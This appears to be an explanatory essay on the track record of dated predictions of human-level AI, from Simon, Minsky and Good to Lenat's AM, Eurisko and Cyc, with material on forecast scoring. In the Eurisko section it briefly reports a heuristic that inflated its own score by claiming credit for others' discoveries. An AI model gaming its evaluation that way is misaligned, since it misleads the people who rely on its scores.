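# How dated predictions of human-level AI have fared, from Simon to Lenat's Cyc to today

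## What is a dated prediction of human-level AI, and how is it judged?

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. A dated prediction says that such a machine will exist by a stated year or within a stated number of years. AI researchers have made these predictions publicly almost since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, predicted that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* lists his claim with a due date of 1985. Many of the predicted dates have passed, but it is usually still hard to tell who was right, partly because of how people worded their predictions and partly because of a quirk in any record of guesses about an event that hasn't happened yet.

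Predictors have had two different ways of building the machine in mind. In the symbolic approach, programmers write knowledge by hand as facts and rules in a formal language, and the program uses logic to draw conclusions from them. A medical program might contain a rule, supplied by a doctor, that a certain fever and a certain blood result together suggest a certain infection. Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is an attempt to encode common sense in this way.

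In machine learning, engineers set up a mathematical model with a great many adjustable numbers and run a procedure that changes the numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, instead of writing the rules themselves. Today's chatbots are machine-learning systems.

### Event, date and confidence

To be graded properly, a prediction needs an event, a date and a confidence, which is the probability that the event happens by the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a recent example. In spring 2026 the institute asked when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and the median expert gave a 50% probability of 2030 or earlier. The event is 80% success on those tasks, the date is 2030 and the confidence is 50%. The question specified a benchmark kept by the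 research organisation METR, so anyone can look up the answer in 2030. Forecasters call the fact that decides a question its resolution criterion.

Most of the famous predictions don't state a level of confidence. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 statements about AI since 1950, 95 of which gave some sort of date for human-level AI. *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post on the same collection, describes the 95 more cautiously, saying they "could be construed" as giving dates, and adds that very few were in a form as convenient as a 50% chance.

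A dated prediction is ambiguous if it gives no probability, because the date depends on the probability. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) reports a survey of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. If asked only when human-level AI will arrive, the group could honestly give any of those years. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts, describes the same problem with individuals in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015). One person "predicts" the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, while another "predicts" the year when it seems almost certain.

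Dates can also be vague. Armstrong had to decide, case by case, whether a phrase like "within thirty years" was a range or an end-date, and he took the midpoint of anything he read as a range. So "within thirty years" said in 1970 means 1985 if read as a range, or 2000 if read as an end-date.

The predicted event is usually the hardest part to judge. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a grant-maker's search for old forecasts it could score, quotes one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which one measurement can settle. It also quotes one from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that does well on IQ tests and nothing else, so a generous judge could mark the forecast true and a strict one could mark it false without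 either making a mistake.

### Which machine counts

Simon's event was any work a person can do. Read literally, that takes in plumbing.

A second tradition uses conversation. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Armstrong and Sotala summarise Turing's own forecast as a 30% pass rate by 2000. The 30% is how often the machine fools the judge, so it is part of the predicted event, not a measure of Turing's confidence. Although they are trying to make predictions more precise, on the next page they restate the forecast as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", which omits the pass rate and leaves the event less clearly defined.

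The third definition comes from expert surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore cases where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and consider whether such machines were feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them.

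A machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A chatbot that a judge can't tell from a person passes the Turing test, but it fails the other two definitions if it can't install the wiring in a new house (a task that the researchers in Grace's survey put 17 years away in 2023). If a system with robot bodies did every job as well as people do, but at a hundred times the wage, it would fulfill Simon's prediction without being HLMI, because it would be neither better nor cheaper than people. A machine that did meet the HLMI definition might fail the Turing test by multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly, if its builders had never trained it to hide that ability. One could object that passing for a person is itself a task, and the definition doesn't settle whether it counts.

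HLMI also has a second, much weaker meaning. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran the survey of most-cited scientists in 2012 and 2013, defined it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions most working people are in. Muehlhauser tried to tighten the wording by requiring a machine to perform 95% of the occupations in official US statistics at the level of the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. A machine at that cost limit would meet his definition but fall far short of Grace's. People sometimes confuse the two meanings of HLMI. For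 example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the dates from Grace's survey but defines HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's words.

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is now the common name for human-level AI, and it has no agreed test. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* defines it as an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. But even a shared definition doesn't guarantee agreement. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews gave 103 researchers one definition (a wide range of intellectual tasks, at least at the level of a well-trained person), and 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey is small, and even one ten times larger would only measure researchers' opinions.

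*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "It's a small survey, and a larger one would still only record opinions.")*

Researchers can also define human-level AI differently without noticing. AI Impacts points to interviews in which Alexander Kruel asked when machines would be roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean a system that processes information on the same principles as people, perhaps with different abilities. Nils Nilsson took it to mean doing around 80% of human jobs as well as people or better. On a short questionnaire, both would have given only a year, which would have hidden the difference.

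The wording of a question alone can move the predicted year by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would outperform people in every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation", or may start thinking about adoption rather than capability. The gap remained in the next round, answered in December 2024, with 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

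The resolution criterion can also change what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like a "rapid" AI scenario. The resulting figure, 23%, can be misread as the probability of that scenario by 2030. The institute reworded its report after criticism, according to an update posted under *Introducing LEAP*.

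### Scoring a probability

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches the results. About 70% of the things they give a 70% chance should happen. Calibration takes many forecasts to measure, and it is only one part of forecasting skill. Open Philanthropy notes that someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but gives no useful information.

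The Brier score for a single forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Forecasters then average over many questions. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25, so an average above that is worse than a shrug.

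Because the error is squared, forecasters get the lowest expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is *q* and announces *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). They control only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. A researcher who believes 30% but announces 90% to get a headline has an expected score of 0.57, compared with 0.21 for announcing 30%. Comparisons between people still need care, because a weather forecaster has easier questions than someone forecasting rare disasters.

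A single failure is little evidence about the calibration of anyone who gave a probability. A calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong one time in ten, and an event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen. At least six failures in ten independent forecasts at 90% would be strong evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries. But human-level AI arrives only once. Astral Codex Ten gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If it came in 2036, those forecasts would score 0.06, 0.25 and 0.06, and all three scores would depend on the same event. If 2027 ends without AGI, the 25% forecast will score 0.06, which is only weak evidence against it.

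Simon didn't give a probability for his prediction. It can still be judged false if, by 1985, machines couldn't do all the work a man can do. How badly the failure reflects on his judgement depends on the probability he meant by "will". A 99% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.98, and a 55% forecast would get 0.30.

### Why the record runs one way

Until human-level AI arrives, the only predictions that can be proven wrong are those whose dates have passed. Suppose that in 1990 ten people predicted ten different years for human-level AI, from 2000 to 2090 at ten-year intervals, and that the true date is 2045. Five of them are too early and five too late, so the group isn't biased in either direction. But a critic who checks the predictions in 2026 will find three wrong, all of them too optimistic, and seven undecided. The critic would find the same if the true date were 2300 and all ten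 predictions were too early.

Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 predictions in their database that had already failed by 2012. All 15 were too early, because no prediction could prove too late until human-level AI arrived. Those 15 were still wrong, but a count of expired dates can't show whether predictors as a whole leaned towards optimism. Stated probabilities would help, because if a group had put 80% on arrival by 2020, its failure to arrive by then would count against the group as a whole.

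Predictions of later dates are also less likely to be recorded. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* found that a widely used database had logged this as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor, who had committed himself just as firmly. Other late predictions are never stated publicly. If ten people write books about 2050, those who expect human-level AI before then will mention it, but those who expect it later may not. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, where everyone has to answer, and very roughly estimated the combined effect of such biases at less than a decade.

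Predictions of narrower events avoid the problem, because some of those events have already happened and a predicted date can prove too late. In 2016 AI researchers gave dates for specific feats, including writing a high school history essay and beating people at the video game Angry Birds. By the count in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, six of their dates were too early and six were too late.

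## What did the first AI researchers predict, and did they say it?

### Simon's ten-year predictions

Simon made his first dated predictions in a 1957 lecture, a few years before he wrote about "any work a man can do". He wrote the lecture with his colleague Allen Newell and gave it to a meeting of operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) has long extracts. Simon said that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about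 programs.

Simon expected all of this by 1967. The chess prediction is the easiest to judge, and it was off by thirty years, since IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match until 1997. His proviso about the rules doesn't excuse the error, because the best chess programs of 1967 played at an amateur level.

The theorem prediction failed too, though what counts as "important" is arguable. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), halfway to the deadline, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that computers had proved elementary theorems, sometimes more neatly than their programmers would have, but had not produced "much really original 'thought'". His example was a clever proof of a theorem already in Euclid, that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof compares the triangle with its mirror image.

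On a generous reading, Simon's music prediction had almost come true before he made it. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and he told his audience that a competent judge found the results "aesthetically interesting". He didn't say how many critics would have to agree, or how much better than "interesting" the music had to be to have "considerable aesthetic value". The psychology prediction is more clearly wrong, since most psychologists in 1967 were not expressing their theories as programs or as statements about programs.

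None of these feats would amount to human-level AI, although some early researchers thought chess came close. Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early AI forecasts in their original context, quotes a later account of the young researchers' faith that the essence of great chess would turn out to be the core of human thought. Simon ended his list with a claim about general ability, that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser thinks Simon probably meant the next few decades. That seems right, but Simon gave no year, so he can't be shown to have missed a deadline.

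Simon had little evidence, and he admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, found mathematical proofs. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors, and another computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He concluded from these examples that computers could already show intuition and insight, and were starting to handle the kind of loosely defined problem an executive faces when drafting a sick-leave policy.

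In 1998, a year after Deep Blue's win, the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. In his reply (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998), Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. He didn't explain how he was scoring them, though he had allowed ten years for a chess champion and it took forty. Perhaps he meant that he had been right about what computers would do, and regarded the date as a detail.

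### The twenty-year sentence

Writers give two different dates for Simon's better-known claim, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser quotes it from a 1960 text, which *This week in The History of AI*, a web column, identifies as *The New Science of Management Decision*. Other sources, including the *Herbert A. Simon* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned online list of failed predictions, cite his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The two versions of the sentence are almost identical, so Simon probably reused the earlier text. In that case the deadline was 1980 rather than 1985, though machines couldn't do all human work in either year.

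The passage around Simon's prediction matters more than its date. Simon was discussing which jobs people would still hold in twenty years, and he distinguished what machines could do from what it would be economical to have them do. He relied on the idea of comparative advantage. Suppose one machine can do the bookkeeping of ten clerks or the digging of two labourers. It beats people at both jobs, but a firm with only a few machines gains more by using them for bookkeeping and hiring people to dig. Simon expected people to keep work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. The same distinction appears in *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a paper from the research institute RAND, which states that as the technical problems are solved, the choice between a person and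 a computer depends less on feasibility and more on economics.

Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't so clear Simon was talking about HLMI. Under the definition in Grace's surveys, which includes cost, Muehlhauser is right, because Simon expected people to remain more cost-effective in much work. But comparative advantage explains why a person might keep a job that a machine could also do. It doesn't weaken Simon's claim that machines could do the job, which he introduced with the word "technologically". Simon's list of human work does favour Muehlhauser's reading in one respect, because it includes some problem solving, which would be odd to leave to people if he expected machines to be good at everything.

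In context, Simon was not predicting that machines would replace all workers by 1980. His prediction about what machines would be able to do was still false, because machines with those abilities didn't exist at any price. The entry in Boys Who Cried AI omits the surrounding passage, as do most people who quote the sentence.

### Minsky, McCarthy and the people they didn't convince

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961, at age 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". If he meant his own lifetime, the period has ended, because he died in 2016, and no machine had done so by then. But "may" commits him to very little, since someone who put the chance at 20% could have said the same thing.

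By 1967 Minsky was much more confident. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but chess is only one part of intellect. Minsky's prediction is the safest early quotation to hold against the founders, because he published it himself, it covers nearly all of human intellect, and it has a rough deadline. Muehlhauser defends several other early statements but not this one.

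The evidence on John McCarthy is weaker. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, he had the "then-plausible" aim of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. No such machine existed by 1973. But this was a goal, which a person can set without expecting to reach it, and Moravec reported it 25 years later. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that it is almost impossible to get wrong. Muehlhauser couldn't find McCarthy giving a similar estimate before 1977, and he guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were much the same as Simon's and Minsky's. McCarthy's own recollection supports this guess. In 2006 he said that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting with which most histories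 of AI begin, had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than the participants had thought.

Those who doubted these men included John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers. At a panel discussion in 1961, he described the limits of the programs of the day. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false", and Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. Minsky then suggested that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might need only more memory to be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times faster than a 704. Minsky also offered some bets on how well the 704 could eventually read print and handwriting, and Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

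Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the Dartmouth workshop and was on the same panel. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came, though he expected remarkable advances in some kinds of AI programming within ten or twenty years. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was even less definite. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers, which left 15 years to use it, though he said the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

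Simon and Minsky were therefore not speaking for everyone in the field. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications give no view on how long human-level AI would take, and he suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. It is harder to say what a careful outsider should have believed. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge that the Dartmouth workshop proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, despite being "wildly inaccurate". Muehlhauser thinks that fewer than 15 hours of reading, mostly of optimists, might well have made him an optimist too, but that more than 40 hours would probably have led him to agree with Shannon and Pierce. He can't really know that, because he read the material knowing what happened over the next fifty years, as he acknowledges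 about one sceptic's work.

### I. J. Good's moving date

Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, gave a date for advanced AI at least four times in twelve years, so he is the one early predictor whose changes of mind are easy to follow.

| Year | What would exist | Good's date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 (lecture in December 1958) | A "really useful" artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989, if within 100 years |
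| 1962 | Machines that design better machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Within the twentieth century, "more probable than not" |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1984 to 2004 |

The earliest estimate comes from *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), in which Good guessed that an artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to build. That gives the range in the table, about 13 to 30 years. The guess applied only if someone built such a brain in the next hundred years, which he thought was "odds on", meaning better than even. Suppose he meant 60%. Then even if he was certain of his range, he was giving only a 60% chance of an artificial brain by 1989. Since none had appeared by then, his Brier score would be 0.36, which is poor but far from disgraceful.

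Good set a high standard for "really useful". He thought that no mechanical brain would meet it until it was near a "critical size", at which it could start designing a better machine than itself. After that, he expected an "explosion" in which people handed all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

The 1962 date is probably the old estimate with its range removed, because 20 years after December 1958 is December 1978. Good thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that a machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. He put the price at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He also warned that he might be wrong, and that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for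 finding information.

Good had begun to expect a later date by the time of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which he drafted in 1963 and revised in 1964. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a higher standard than human-level AI, but Good thought the difference was small, because doubling the cost of a machine of ordinary human ability would probably make it ultraintelligent. He expected that by about 1980 people working closely with computers would achieve enough to attract large grants for further development, so he can't still have been expecting the machine in 1978.

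In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. Muehlhauser gives the paper's predicted date as "c. 1994 ± 10". Good's central date had become sixteen years later since 1962, so by his own estimate the machine was further away in 1970 than it had been eight years earlier. He was right to revise, given how little had happened, but he didn't revise enough. Every date in the table has passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

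He predicted the kind of machine much more accurately. In 1965 Good expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, so that instructing it would resemble teaching a child. He thought its designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because the network would largely handle meaning itself. This design is closer to today's machine-learning systems than to the hand-written rules that most of the field turned to next.

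### The *Life* article

Minsky said he never made the most extreme prediction of the period, which *Life* magazine published in November 1970. In "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. A few months later it would be at genius level. Darrach added that other researchers found this timetable a little wishful and commonly said "give us 15 years".

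If Minsky said it, he was predicting human-level AI between 1973 and 1978, and he was badly wrong. The other researchers predicted it within 15 years, by 1985, and were also badly wrong.

Minsky denied making the prediction as soon as he saw it in print. Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, two historians whom Muehlhauser cites, say he wrote a long rebuttal disowning the quotations. He said in a later interview that Darrach had made the quotation up. His early denial counts in his favour because the prediction hadn't yet failed in 1970, but he may have been embarrassed to see a careless remark in a national magazine.

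Darrach also got a lot wrong. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that with the right equipment the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from earth, but Crevier says it "could barely negotiate straight corridors". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, told McCorduck that Darrach had described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him and had been switching computer systems throughout his visit. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

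That is reason enough not to treat the quotation as reliable, but it doesn't prove that Minsky said nothing like it. Raphael could speak for events at Stanford, but Minsky worked at MIT. Minsky's later account of his views in 1970 is also hard to check. He said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky saying this is from 1981. In 2016, Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal.

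Minsky's own published prediction casts doubt on the quotation. If the quotation is accurate, he went from "within a generation" in 1967 to as little as three years in 1970, then denied saying so within weeks. It is better to use the 1967 sentence, which was itself too optimistic, and to treat the *Life* article as evidence of what a journalist was willing to print. Armstrong and colleagues come close to this when they cite a 1970 work by Darrach, apparently the same article, as an example of the claim that AI is "just around the corner". Their sentence is about computer scientists, philosophers and journalists, and Darrach was a journalist.

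### From general intelligence to expert systems

After about 1973, researchers mostly stopped giving dates. In a collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two of them and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other. Both men based their predictions on when growing computer power would match an estimate of the brain's.

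The early programs had not scaled up. Crevier writes that their techniques worked only on carefully simplified problems in restricted areas. Danny Hillis, who first visited MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, remembered it being in "explosive growth" and wondered whether general intelligence might be near. When he joined the laboratory a few years later, the problems looked harder, and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". Critical official reviews and funding cuts added to the pessimism, though many researchers had never been optimistic. In a 1972 survey, the largest group expected to wait more than fifty years for human-level AI.

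Historians disagree about when the first AI winter began, and even about whether the later 1970s were a bad time for AI. Some say it began around 1973. The textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig start their "dose of reality" in 1966, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because hopes for general intelligence and money for AI were moving in different directions. Nilsson says that during the 1970s the field turned from general problem-solving systems to "expert programs", partly because general intelligence was so hard.

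Those became the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that apply hand-written rules from one specialist field. The first commercial success was R1, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders for computer systems. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and AI grew from an industry worth a few million dollars in 1980 to one worth billions in 1988. (Boys Who Cried AI has the field in the middle of its second winter in 1985, which is hard to square with those figures.)

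Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed, but thinks this boom was mainly about selling narrow programs, not predicting human-level AI, and his examples support him. *Fortune* opened a 1982 article by asking whether researchers were on the threshold of "genuine intelligence", then spent most of it on how hard it was to make even simple programs work. The researcher Patrick Winston told the magazine he feared that "romantic expectations" would end in great disappointment, "as happened before". Two years later, *Fortune* reported that Minsky and others thought the new systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the top of the boom, to warn of what would follow if expectations got too high.

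In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, alongside work on chip design and how people interact with machines. The plan had a deadline but no agreed test for "intelligent", so it wasn't a dated prediction of human-level AI. By the time the project closed in 1992, its engineers had built prototype computers that ran many steps of logical reasoning in parallel. None could do the ordinary range of human intellectual work, and none became an important commercial product.

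The announcement had a large effect abroad, regardless of what the machines could do. Britain restored AI funding that it had cut in the 1970s. American companies formed a research consortium to keep up with Japan, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, where Lenat began Cyc.

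## What did Lenat predict for Cyc, and what happened?

In the late 1990s, Lenat made his boldest prediction, that a "generally intelligent artifact" would exist by 2020 or 2025. The dates come from two magazine articles, by Otis Port in *Business Week* (1997) and Daniel Lyons in *Forbes* (1998). No paper or talk by Lenat has turned up that gives either year. The most likely source is *Computers versus Common Sense*, a lecture he gave at Google in 2006. He promised in the abstract to explain what the timetable "realistically" was, but gave no date there.

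The 2020 prediction is therefore second-hand, like the one *Life* attributed to Minsky, though there is no sign that Lenat ever disowned it. It is fairer to judge him mainly by his forecasts for Cyc, because he published several of them himself and some are precise enough to check.

### Why AM and Eurisko ran out of discoveries

Lenat came to Cyc after writing two programs that made discoveries for a while and then stopped. The first was the Automated Mathematician, or AM, his doctoral project at Stanford in 1976. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. One heuristic was to look for a slightly looser version of any concept that turned out to have very few examples. AM kept a scored list of possible tasks, always did the highest-scoring one, and added any new tasks and concepts that came out of it. In this way it reached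 the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), none of which Lenat had put in. But he helped by looking through the output and renaming concepts he recognised, such as the prime numbers, which AM would have given a label like "concept-421".

After a time AM returned to elementary arithmetic and stopped, with a warning that no task on its list scored above 200. Lenat explained that each interesting discovery drew on about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. *N* heuristics would therefore make 24*N* contributions, enough for about *N* discoveries. Because AM couldn't invent heuristics, by this count it could make a few hundred discoveries at most. When Lenat added more heuristics by hand, AM found a few more things and stopped again.

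His next program, Eurisko, could make new heuristics as well as new concepts. It became famous in 1981 for winning a tournament of *Traveller*, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Most players brought about 20 large ships, but Eurisko's fleet had 96, mostly slow, heavily armoured ones with many small missiles. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again the next year. According to a *Wired* profile of Lenat, *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), the organisers then threatened to disband the tournament if Eurisko kept playing, so Lenat withdrew.

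Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%. Every morning he went through the heuristics the program had produced overnight, deleted the bad ones and added some of his own. The program needed this supervision. For example, one heuristic rose almost to the highest possible score just by listing itself as a co-discoverer of whatever the other heuristics found.

Eurisko also stopped finding new things, because it made new heuristics by applying other heuristics, and it had a limited supply of those. Lenat decided that people avoid this problem by drawing analogies from everything else they know. A doctor, for example, can think of surrounding an infection the way an army surrounds an enemy. To do the same, a program would need to know about armies and most other things that everybody knows.

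The two programs are decent evidence that a few hundred heuristics aren't enough for open-ended discovery, but they don't show that a few million facts would be. Outsiders also couldn't easily check what the programs' successes depended on. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat had described AM too vaguely for others to rebuild it. Lenat replied that most of their complaints were misreadings. He conceded that he should have provided the code, but he never published it.

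### How the knowledge pump was supposed to work

Lenat planned for Cyc to grow in three steps. First, staff would enter common sense by hand, in a formal language. Once Cyc knew enough, it would start reading ordinary text and asking people about whatever it couldn't follow, and the more it knew, the faster it would learn. Finally, when it had caught up with human knowledge, it would run experiments to discover things nobody knew. Lenat liked to compare the first step to priming a pump, where someone pours in a little water by hand so that the pump can draw up the rest.

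Lenat argued that a program needs some common sense before it can read, so it cannot get all of its common sense from reading. In *CYC* (1995), a report on the project's first decade, he compared "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence using "advocated" instead of "feared". The grammar is identical, but "they" means the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Readers can tell which is meant because they know a few things about police and demonstrators. Lenat thought that statistics about which words tend to occur together would not solve the problem.

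One of the project's early targets was another pair of sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." A program can't make sense of these unless it already has something like the following:

- Napoleon and Wellington were people, and a person who dies stays dead.
- Wellington was still alive in 1821, and he could be saddened only by news that had reached him.
- The two had commanded opposing armies, and people don't usually grieve for an enemy.
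- A soldier can respect a rival, though, and feel his death as a loss.
- When a writer puts one sentence after another like this, the second often describes a result of the first.

Each item requires further facts. Cyc can use the third only if it also stores what armies are, what they do to each other, and that the war had been over for six years. Clive Thompson, who profiled Lenat in 2001, heard that Lenat and his colleagues had covered the walls with sheets of paper, perhaps 150 feet long and 8 feet high, as they tried to write it all down.

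Most of what Cyc's staff entered was too obvious for anyone to have printed. Lenat's examples from 1995 include the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Leaving out an obvious fact could produce strange results. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after melting into slag, because the staff had entered that bronze stays bronze when it melts but hadn't thought to add that a melted statue is no longer a statue.

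In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, estimated that the finished Cyc would need about a million concepts. They supported this figure with several rough calculations. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts per article and got 900,000. Minsky multiplied 200,000 waking hours between birth and age 21 by four new concepts an hour and got 800,000. Another calculation assumed a trillion brain cells, one for each possible link between two concepts, which gives a million concepts because a million times a million is a trillion.

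These figures agree more closely than their inputs justify, since each depends on a number, like four concepts an hour, that somebody more or less made up. They also estimate how much an adult knows, while Lenat's whole schedule depended on how much a program must know before it can learn the rest by reading. Nobody had a way to estimate that second number, and even an exact count of what an adult knows wouldn't reveal it.

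### The moving date

Lenat and two colleagues published the first schedule in 1985. They planned for the staff to encode 400 encyclopedia articles, one of each kind, by 1988, and 30,000 by 1993. The second phase would go faster because the staff could copy an earlier article of the same kind and edit it. After that, Cyc would be ready for research and commercial use. Most articles were a paragraph long, and a paragraph took one person about a day. At 250 working days a year, 30,000 articles come to 120 person-years. The plan allowed 150 person-years for both phases, or about eight years for a team of 20.

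The team soon gave up on the encyclopedia. An article on Napoleon doesn't mention that dead people stay dead, because its writer assumes readers know it, and Cyc lacked this kind of knowledge. So the staff turned to encoding what writers leave unsaid. By 1986 Lenat had raised his estimate of the total effort from 150 person-years to at least 1,000, and probably twice that. Around 1990 the team replaced Cyc's formal language, which couldn't easily express statements like "Israel believes the U.S. wanted" something, and had to re-enter much of the old material.

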